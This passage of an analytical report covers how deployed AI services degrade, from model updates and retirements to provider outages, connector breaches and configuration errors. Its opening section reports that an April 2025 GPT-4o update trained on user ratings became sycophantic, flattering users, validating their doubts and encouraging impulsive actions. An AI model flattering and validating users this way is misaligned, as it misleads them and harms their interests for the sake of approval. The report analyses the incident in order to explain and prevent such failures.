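On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or inclined to please users even when that did them no good. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

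The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. During this stage of training, a model writes answers, the reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

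The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and it also did well in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the test results and launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it. But the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so an update that made answers more pleasing was likely to do well in it.

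By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the sycophantic version for about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

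### Three changes to Claude Code

A service can get worse even if the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Result |
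|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorten waits that made the program look frozen | Users found the assistant less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make it quicker to resume a session | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model lost the reasons for its earlier actions |
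| System prompt limited to 25 words the text between tool calls, and to 100 words most final answers | 16 to 20 April | Offset the wordiness of a new model, Opus 4.7 | Coding quality fell, with a 3% drop on one test |

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Somebody who resumed an old session on 30 March could have met both of the first two problems. Somebody who had set the effort to high by hand and never took a long break would have met neither. Anthropic had fixed both by 10 April and did not introduce the third until 16 April. From outside, the combined effect looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

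The deletion bug got through human and automated code review and several layers of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

The shorter prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

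The effort setting was a different sort of mistake because Anthropic knew about the trade-off. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change in a notice inside the program. It later added reminders that users could change the setting, but these did little because most people never change a default, and most users stayed on medium.

Companies that called Claude directly through the API were unaffected, but the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other companies use to build their own agents. A company using the SDK could have kept the same model throughout and still had a worse service, because the SDK sat between its code and the model.

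### An index that no longer matched its questions

The index incident that Paul and Nandy describe, in which a mismatch raised no error and went unnoticed for nine days, began with a scheduled job. The service's search step uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The service embeds its documents in advance. When a question arrives, a query encoder embeds it too, and the search fetches the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness between a question vector *q* and a document vector *d* is cosine similarity, *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This measure is meaningful only if the same model produced both vectors.

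A job re-embedded the documents with a newer OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, while the query encoder kept using the older text-embedding-ada-002. Both models produce vectors of 1,536 numbers by default, so the software could still compare them. The average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. But the search still returned a fixed number of the closest documents, however far away they were, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text until a user complained.

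The similarity of 0.41 is puzzling, because vectors from two separately trained models would normally have a similarity near zero. The incident comes from one of the anonymised company reports, but the mechanism is sound whatever the exact figure is.

Paul and Nandy open their paper with a related case, in which a rebuild changed how the system scaled its vectors. About 40% of the fetched documents became irrelevant, and answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody noticed for eleven days. Storing the embedding model's name with the index, and refusing questions embedded by any other model, would have stopped the first incident but probably not the second. Running a few dozen questions with known correct documents after every rebuild would probably have caught both.

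### A better average with worse answers for some

Suppose the airline is considering a new drafting model. Of its 20,000 daily requests, 18,000 concern simple tickets and 2,000 concern tickets that combine several airlines. The old model gets 1% of each group wrong, or 180 + 20 = 200 wrong decisions a day. The new one gets 0.5% of the simple tickets and 4% of the combined ones wrong, or 90 + 80 = 170. Overall accuracy rises from 99% to 99.15%, so the airline would probably accept the update, even though passengers with combined tickets would receive four times as many wrong decisions.

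Real updates follow this pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model every question 50 times and changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

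| Update | Subject | Change in average (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
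| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update Xu and Wu studied made answers to some questions reliably worse, even when average accuracy rose. When they shuffled the answers at random between the old and new models, their method found almost no reliable changes, so chance does not explain the results. The losses can also be concentrated in one subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy on all knowledge questions went up, but accuracy on 57 medical questions dropped from 71.3% to 68.1%, which would have made a clinic's chatbot worse.

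Instruction-following scores fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under looser scoring that tolerated small differences in layout. The drop was therefore almost entirely due to format. A person reading the answers might not notice, but in a chained service a program often reads them. If the airline's payment tool expects a bare number and gets one in bold type, the step can fail even if the drafting model reasoned well.

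These percentages are probably higher than a typical deployer would see. Xu and Wu avoided tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because those tests can't reveal a change. The tests they chose included olympiad mathematics, which is harder than most refund requests.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found the same mixture of gains and losses in small open-weight models. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 over 2,000 questions but did worse in law, and Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but did worse in physics. Running each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had reliably changed. Cacioli's counts are less solid than Xu and Wu's because the changed Llama questions total 591 in one place and 426 in another. The study's check against chance also appears to test only whether gains outnumber losses, not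 whether the individual changes are real. Cacioli also cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

An update to the checking model carries the same risk. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a query, and reports that losses between versions became rarer as a model line matured. It also suggests that judges following a rigid series of steps are fragile, because a small shift at one step can reverse the final verdict.

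Predicting which requests the new model will get wrong might let a deployer keep an update's gains and avoid its losses. A request is called a negative flip if the old model answered it correctly and the new one does not. The negative flip rate is Pr(new wrong | old right), the share of previously correct answers that the new model gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested ways to predict flips in six updates of open-weight models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparisons between the two versions more often helped with code and hard mathematics, but no signal was best in every case.

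They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some flips but loses some answers that only the new model gets right. One of the three trials they describe in detail brought a clear net gain of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a set of 164 programming problems. They had picked the signals after seeing the results. The method also requires the old model to remain available, which a provider may not allow for long.

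### Pinned versions and moving aliases

Providers usually let a deployer call a model by either a pinned version or a moving alias. A pinned version has a dated name, such as claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, and always refers to the same release. A moving alias is undated and refers to whichever release the provider currently assigns to it. With an alias, the provider decides when the airline's drafting model changes, and the airline may learn of the change from its passengers. ChatGPT users were in a similar position with GPT-4o, which received five major updates under one name in its first year. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where the provider offers it, so that the deployer controls when an update happens.

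Pinning keeps only the model from changing. The airline's own prompt, index and tools can still change, as can any default set by a software kit between its code and the model. The provider may also change the hardware and software that run the model. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next, which it took as a sign of unannounced infrastructure changes. A single failure could also be chance. *You've Changed* (2025) argues that because providers disclose so little, deployers should keep testing a model for changes even when nobody has announced one.

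Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. The deployer must move to another model before the shutdown date, when the pinned version stops working. In effect, pinning replaces a surprise update with one that has a deadline. Sometimes many models retire on the same day, as when OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and several others to shut down on 23 October 2026.

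A deployer that stays pinned to a model version for as long as possible may skip the next version and make a larger jump. Xu and Wu's results suggest that the larger jump isn't necessarily worse. On a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 15.6% of knowledge questions changed reliably in one direction or the other, compared with 13.2% and 12.0% for the two separate steps. In mathematics, the direct move changed fewer questions than either step did, since some changes cancelled out. A deployer that skips a version also migrates once instead of twice.

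Whether anyone tests the replacement matters more. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved applications off retired models. About 93% replaced the old model's name with a new one in the existing code. Only 8% changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned any evaluation or regression suite. Some developers may have run tests without mentioning them, and public code includes many hobby projects. Even so, most of these projects seem to have treated the new model as a drop-in replacement.

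### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of requests, each with a way of judging the answer, that a team reruns after every change to check that what used to work still works. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the method of ranking documents or a major part of the document collection changes. The last condition would have covered the airline's rebuild. The new answers must stay within the same limits as the old ones, for instance by containing no new factual errors and still refusing what the service ought to refuse, but their wording can differ.

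Tursio, a company whose software turns questions in plain English into database queries, found its test suite valuable when it twice had to change models. It had a year's notice that its first model would be retired, but only three months' notice for the replacement. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's prompts passed all their tests on the original GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less, so it would leave out a sort by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the next program could not read.

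A 2% loss can matter because each question to Tursio triggers an average of 33 model calls. If 2% of calls went wrong independently, about half of all questions would involve at least one faulty call (1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 49%). This is only an illustration, since the company measured failed tests, not failed calls. After its engineers rewrote the prompts with more explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test. But they had used the same tests to find what needed rewriting, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would handle questions outside the suite. Tripathi and colleagues recognised this limit and built a further set of 110 questions from real use, including harder ones with vaguer wording.

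The customer service company Verint had to move a larger service, which answers 5.3 million chats a month from its clients' documents. The model it used, Claude 3 Haiku, was approaching retirement. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they narrowed down the candidates to replace it. They first dropped two open-weight OpenAI models that could not reliably produce the XML the product required. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until they added examples of correct output to the prompt. They then compared the remaining models with the old one on correct answers, frequency of "I don't know" responses, speed and style.

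Another model graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades. Even the best grading method accepted an estimated 38% of the wrong answers on Verint's own test set, so Casey and colleagues used the human checks to correct the comparison and calculate its uncertainty. They eliminated three candidates because the results could not rule out a loss of accuracy. Qwen3-32B became the main replacement. Its accuracy on Verint's own questions was an estimated 9.8 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2. The interval is wide because that test set had only 51 questions.

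Unlike Tursio, Verint gained little from rewriting its prompt. It chose Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files, but neither manual changes nor two automatic tools produced a prompt for that model that was clearly better on both test sets. One tool's version made answers to a public set of questions less accurate. The results may differ because Tursio's prompts had relied on the old model to guess what users meant and to write exact database syntax, whereas Verint's asked for plain answers from supplied documents. A deployer can't tell in advance whether a rewrite will help, so it has to run the old prompt on the new model before deciding.

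## How a service breaks when a provider or connector fails, changes or withdraws

A deployer can pin its model, test every update and keep its own systems working, but its service can still break because it relies on companies the deployer doesn't control. The airline's refund assistant works only while the model provider's API responds, the payment company keeps its data format unchanged and both companies continue selling to the airline. It also depends on attackers not gaining control of its connectors, which are the software and credentials that link one company's system to another's.

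### When the provider is down or slow

The deployer usually sees this failure first as timeouts and error codes in its own logs, and the provider's status page may lag behind. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, reconstructed a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. Users began reporting problems at about 17:30, and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. It identified the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and declared the incident over at 20:56. OpenAI spent most of that time finding the cause, which a customer can't speed up. In a similar outage, the airline would receive about 360 refund requests before the provider began to investigate and about 2,900 by the end.

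*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) is a rare account from inside a provider. It classifies 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models for customers. Most began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model onto the processors and runs each request.

| Where the fault lay | Incidents | Share | Most common form within the category |
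|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts (40%) |
| Infrastructure, such as servers and storage | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment templates (26%) |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing headers, the labels sent with a request (81%) |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faults during a rollout (33%) |

Engine timeouts alone made up about a quarter of all the incidents. In 74% of incidents, the main error was code 500, which means only that something went wrong on the server. In 115 cases, Microsoft's monitoring raised an alarm before any customer complained, but it missed the other 41. Customers can therefore notice a fault before the provider does.

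*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) gives repair times for the same incidents. The median was between six and eight hours, depending on the month. The slowest quarter took at least 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. In 48% of cases, engineers changed nothing and watched until the fault passed. So waiting is often the right response, but a deployer can't tell in the first few minutes whether the fault will last ten minutes or two days.

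Almost all the incidents (96%) affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers call a particular model. This suggests that a deployer could often keep its service running by switching to another endpoint at the same provider. But the study includes only incidents graded 2 or 2.5 on Microsoft's severity scale, which runs from 0 (the worst) to 4. It therefore leaves out any larger outages in those months, which would be the most likely to affect several endpoints at once.

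A request that times out may also have succeeded. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that the platform's front end reported as timed out but the servers behind it later finished successfully. If the airline's payment tool met the same fault and tried again, it could pay a passenger twice. The airline can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and using a payment company that ignores repeats of that number. Microsoft reduced its own timeouts by keeping connections active during long requests, for instance by sending the answer piece by piece. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May.

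During an outage the deployer still controls how long it waits, how often it retries (each layer of retries multiplies the load) and what it tells its users. An airline, for example, can queue refund requests and write to passengers that an answer will take a day, but it can't do that with a service that rebooks people at the gate, because they can't wait that long.

### What public outage records show

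The largest public collection of provider incidents is a registry that Wu (2026) describes in *AIDA* and compiled from status pages, archived copies and user reports. It covers 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu counted 175 disruptions at OpenAI that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, totalling 887 hours, and 303 at Anthropic, totalling 838 hours. Each total is more than 5% of the period.

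Any one customer may have lost less time than that, because an hour counts in full even if the fault affected one product or a small share of requests. Chu and colleagues' figures, which end in August 2024, imply much less downtime. The outage minutes on the providers' status pages add up to 0.64% of the time for ChatGPT and 0.50% for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The two studies cover different years and products, so the gap doesn't show that reliability became ten times worse.

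Published figures can also overstate the availability a particular deployer gets. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute, because only some users are affected. When Chu and colleagues applied that rule to Anthropic's API, 1,675 minutes of outage, all partial, counted as 502. A deployer whose requests all failed during those minutes would have lost service for all 1,675.

ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports a sharp rise in complaints on Downdetector, a site where users report faults. Four large AI apps had a combined six days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. A day counted if complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. If that median covers the whole period, some of the rise may reflect growth in use, because a service that gained many users would pass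 the threshold more easily.

Deployers rarely learn why an outage happened. According to Wu, 95% of providers' status reports give no root cause. Similarly, only 33 of 542 incident reports in Chu and colleagues' older data included a postmortem.

Wu also studied what stops during an outage, using automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already in use traded at their normal rate. Wu attributes this to traders using AI to write the programs, which then run without calling a model. The size of the fall is uncertain, because an hourly estimate across all 17 model companies in the study showed no clear change. The airline could still use the same approach and have an ordinary program calculate refunds on simple tickets from the fare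 table, so that those refunds continue when the drafting model is down.

### When an interface changes

An API's schema specifies the names and types of the fields the API accepts and returns. After a schema change, an ordinary program that can't find a field will often stop with an error, and an engineer can trace the cause within minutes. A model may instead carry on without the field and write a plausible reply.

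A change in what a field means is harder to notice than a missing field. Suppose the payment company starts treating amounts as cents instead of dollars. The airline's tool sends 250 for a $250 payment, and the passenger receives $2.50. The field has the same name and still contains a whole number, so neither company's software reports a problem.

Breaking changes to a tool's schema caused eight (5.3%) of the 150 incidents that Paul and Nandy studied. The kits that developers use to build agents also change. In *Bugs in Modern LLM Agent Frameworks* (2026), Zhu, Wu and colleagues sorted 998 bug reports from two of these kits, CrewAI and LangChain. In 22%, a change to the kit's interface had broken assumptions in the code built on it. In another 33%, developers had misunderstood how to use the interface. Only 100 of the bugs caused a crash, while 781 left the program running but doing the wrong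 thing or failing to finish its task reliably.

A later version of the study, *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, covers five kits and uses different categories. It found that interface changes caused 12% of bugs, so the 22% is not a stable estimate. The finding that crashes are rare is more consistent. Crashes made up 5.5% of the sample, compared with 51.4% in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, the software used to build and train neural networks. Zhu and colleagues say this is partly because agent kits tolerate faults, so a run can continue after a step has gone wrong. Developers presumably found many of these bugs before launch, so the percentages show which kinds of fault occur, not how often live services fail.

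An interface can also stay the same while the system behind it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model endpoints at ten providers over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each model assigned to possible next tokens and found 37 likely changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks, which hosts models for other companies, had nine changes across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. A shift in probabilities shows that something changed, but not that the answers got worse.

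A deployer can decide where a supplier's interface change enters its own service. If the airline sends all calls to the payment company through one small program, it can check the data and make repairs in one place. On a test system, Paul and Nandy eliminated 92% of failures at the boundaries between components by checking the type of every value that crossed them. But a type check would accept the 250 cents. To catch that error, the airline would have to compare the amount that reached the passenger's card with the amount it had approved.

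### When a provider ends access

A provider whose servers are working normally may still stop serving a deployer for safety, legal or commercial reasons. The deployer may learn of this from an announcement. If not, it may see an "access denied" error, which looks much like the error for an expired key or an unpaid bill, so its engineers may start by checking their own account.

On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought the programming tool Cursor, OpenAI said that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. That left 76 days, less than half of the six months' notice that OpenAI promises before it retires a generally available model. Such a promise protects customers when a model is retired for everyone, but not necessarily when one customer loses access to a model that others can still buy.

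Companies whose programmers use Cursor buy from Cursor, not from OpenAI, so they depend on Cursor to warn them of any loss of OpenAI's models and to offer a substitute. Cursor also offers models from other companies, so the tool would still work without OpenAI's. But a team that had written its instructions for an OpenAI model would have to test them again on another one.

A deployer can also lose access to a model soon after adopting it. Customers reportedly lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days following its launch in June 2026. If the airline had just moved its drafting to a model that became unavailable for 18 days, it would receive 360,000 refund requests during that time. It couldn't queue them all, as it might during a six-hour outage, and on the first day it might not know how long the suspension would last. Pinning wouldn't help, because the pinned version would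 be unavailable.

The airline would still have its prompts, fare rules and test questions if it had stored copies outside the provider's systems. It could return to the previous model if the provider still offered it and the old configuration still worked, so it is worth keeping that configuration for some weeks after a move. A customised version of the model is harder to save, because the provider usually holds the weights.

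### When somebody compromises a connector

Unlike the failures above, the Salesloft Drift incident of August 2025 was an attack. Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It sent details from these chats to the companies' accounts at Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. To do this, it held access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Attackers stole these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from the Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's threat researchers said the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations.

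Classical incident response covers this theft well, and its usual steps apply. The attackers had no lawful authority, so the theft fits even the narrow definition of an incident in the US statute. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce contained it by revoking Drift's tokens. Each affected company then had to find out what the attackers had copied, replace any copied passwords or keys, and tell the people concerned. Nobody had to judge whether a model's answers were right, because the AI in the chat tool played no part in the theft.

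The chain made the attack harder to detect and increased the number of victims. The requests used a valid token from an approved application, so they could look like Drift's normal activity. A customer could have lost data even if its own network was perfectly secure, and its first sign of trouble might have been a message from a supplier. One supplier also held tokens for hundreds of companies, which made it worth attacking. The remedy then caused its own disruption, because revoking every token disconnected all the companies that used Drift with Salesforce, whether or not they had lost anything.

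Attackers can also compromise a connector's software. If an attacker slipped a harmful update into the package that links the airline's assistant to its email system, the package could send every reply correctly while also forwarding a copy of each to a stranger. The airline would notice nothing wrong in the assistant's work, but its network logs might show traffic to an unfamiliar address.

In both kinds of attack, the deployer controls how much access it gives the connector and how quickly it can take that access away. A token that can read only the contact list exposes less than one that can read the whole account. The airline can also fix the version of each package and wait before installing a new one, although urgent security updates limit how long it can wait. To remove access quickly, it needs to know which connectors hold which keys, including those for tools that its staff tried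 once and forgot.

### Why a second provider may not help

The obvious protection against losing a provider is to have another one ready. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.005²). That is about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for a single provider.

However, some failures affect both providers at once. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, in which a share *β* of each provider's failures has a common cause that takes down both. If each provider is unavailable for a share *q* of the time, both are down for approximately *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)². The first term covers common causes and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With *q* = 0.5% and *β* = 10%, both are down about 0.052% of the time, of which 0.05% comes from common causes. The total is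 roughly 20 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both providers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.052% | 4.6 |
| 41% | 0.206% | 18 |
| All | 0.5% | 44 |

The 10% is an assumption. Wu's registry gives a rough idea of how high the share could be. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service the provider depended on and 14% from network routing. If all of these had also hit the second provider, *β* would be 41%. The true share is probably lower, because many cloud faults are local and two providers may use different clouds. The percentages are also uncertain. If 95% of the 709 disruptions have no stated cause, the percentages rest on about 35 cases. Providers may also be more willing to name a cause when another company is at fault.

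AI providers that depend on a shared service can fail at the same time. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 that disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. According to Notebookcheck (2026), subscribing to more than one AI service protects a user only if the services depend on different infrastructure.

The deployer's own software may also make a service and its backup depend on the same provider. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes a fault in CrewAI that affected developers who had chosen models from companies other than OpenAI. When they switched on its planning feature, CrewAI called OpenAI's GPT-4o mini without any notice, and the request failed because they had no OpenAI key. A developer with a key would have seen no error, and might have wrongly believed that a backup using another company's model could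 run without OpenAI.

Even providers that share nothing may fail at the same times. Chu and colleagues found strong weekly patterns in failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose two providers are each down for 0.5% of the week. If all their failures fell within the busiest third of the week, each would be down for 1.5% of those hours. Both would be down at once for 0.0075% of the week, three times the figure for independent failures. An outage at one large provider could also overload another if many customers switched to it at once.

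Adding a second provider can make a service less reliable if the service needs both providers to be working. Suppose the airline buys its assistant's drafting model from one company and its checking model from another. If each provider fails independently 0.5% of the time, the assistant would be unavailable about 1% of the time, twice as long as with one provider. A checker from a different company may catch more errors, but the assistant would be available less often unless each model had a backup.

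Switching to another company's model during an outage is a model migration done in a few minutes. The airline would have to run its regression suite on the backup in advance, and again whenever either model changed. Otherwise, the switch might end a visible outage but cause wrong refunds that nobody notices.

Notebookcheck recommends a more independent backup: a small model that runs on the user's own hardware without an internet connection. It would be weaker than the large cloud models, so the airline might use it only to sort and acknowledge requests. Payments would still have to wait for the main model or a member of staff.

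## How wrong routing, configuration and permissions cause incidents

A backup model helps the airline only if a routing rule sends requests to it when the main provider fails. If an engineer types the wrong model name into that rule, the backup stays idle throughout the outage. The rule is part of the control plane, along with the other settings that determine how the refund assistant handles each request.

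| Part of the control plane | What it determines | A wrong value at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Routing rules | Which model or server handles a request | Refund requests in Spanish go to the baggage chatbot |
| Model settings | How long an answer may be, how much it varies | A low length limit cuts off letters before they state the amount |
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | A leftover test instruction makes the model approve every claim |
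| Safety filters | Which requests and answers the service blocks | A filter for card numbers also blocks ticket numbers |
| Rate limits | How many requests a user or component may send | A limit of 20 a minute, entered as 20 an hour, turns away about 98% of requests |
| Tool permissions | What each tool may read, change or spend | The payment tool may send $5,000 without human approval instead of $500 |
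| Network boundaries | Which other systems a component can reach | A test copy of the assistant can reach the real payment company |

The airline sets most of these values itself, but the provider has its own routing rules, server settings and filters, which the airline cannot see or correct. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists wrong routing between model versions and badly configured canary releases (trial releases to a small share of traffic) among the common control-plane failures. Vardhan notes that such errors rarely show up in tests before launch. Those tests often call the model directly, so they bypass the routing rule.

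### Why one wrong value reaches so many requests

Staged releases don't always cover settings. Cloudflare releases new code to its own employees first, then to a growing percentage of its customers, starting with those on the free plan, but until recently it did not release changes to settings in stages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that a changed setting reached 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

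A change to a setting can take effect quickly, which is useful when the new value blocks an attack but also spreads errors quickly. Such a change can look less risky than new code because it only alters a value that tested code already reads. The refund assistant receives about 830 requests an hour, so if an engineer enters a wrong refund limit and corrects it an hour later, the wrong limit will have applied to about 830 requests. If she had tried it on 1% of traffic first, it would have applied to about eight in that hour.

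### An oversized file at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025, a bad configuration file stopped much of the traffic on Cloudflare's network, disrupting ChatGPT and Claude. The outage also hit X, Spotify and Uber, according to Vonng (2025). Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request used to make the estimate. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and at the time Cloudflare sent each new copy to its whole network at once.

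*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see the details of some underlying tables. The query that built a file of features for the traffic software didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicates. The file then contained more than 200 features, the most the software had reserved memory for, and the software crashed.

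Prince's numbers are not quite consistent. He writes that the file doubled in size, which would raise the number of features from the usual 60 or so to about 120, but that number must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.

Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but this did not protect the network, because a single updated part of the database could produce a bad file for all of it. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the network failed or recovered depending on which part of the database had run the latest query. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, happened to go down too, and engineers suspected a large attack.

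An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not focus on restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new copies, then put an earlier version in place. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. By this timeline the main disruption lasted about three hours, although Cloudflare's later plan gives two hours and ten minutes.

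The bad file crashed the newer version of the traffic software, causing an outage. For customers on the older version, the software kept running but silently gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots blocked real visitors.

Validating the generated file would have prevented both. A program could have counted the features before publication and kept the previous file if there were more than 200. Cloudflare (2026) reports that its systems now reject a configuration they cannot read and keep using the last good one. The company also built Snapstone, which releases settings in stages and rolls them back if measurements worsen.

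A smaller Cloudflare outage on 20 February 2026 gives some evidence that applying changes in stages limits the damage. A faulty change withdrew some customers' blocks of internet addresses from the network, which made their services unreachable. Cloudflare was applying the change in stages, and its engineers stopped it after it removed about 1,100 blocks, or 25% of those in the programme. The incident still lasted more than six hours, mostly because of the repairs. Engineers had to restore by hand the settings for about 300 blocks, which a software bug had deleted.

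### OpenAI's engineers lose access to their clusters

OpenAI had an outage of more than four hours on 11 December 2024, after it installed software meant to improve reliability. The company runs its models on large groups of servers, called clusters, which it manages with Kubernetes. Kubernetes has its own control plane, in a narrower sense of the term, which administers the cluster and helps services find one another, while the servers process users' requests.

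According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the new software collected measurements from these control planes. Its configuration made every server in a cluster carry out operations that took more work in larger clusters. If the work per operation is proportional to the number of servers *N*, and all *N* servers carry it out, the total load grows as *N*². To use invented sizes, a cluster of 5,000 servers would then have 2,500 times the load of a test cluster of 100. A difference like this shows why OpenAI could try the software on a test cluster the day before and find nothing wrong.

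The fault also took time to appear. Each server kept copies of the addresses it used to contact other services, and these still worked after a control plane had failed. The copies expired over about 20 minutes. OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 pm, so the rollout was almost over when customers first had trouble at 3:16.

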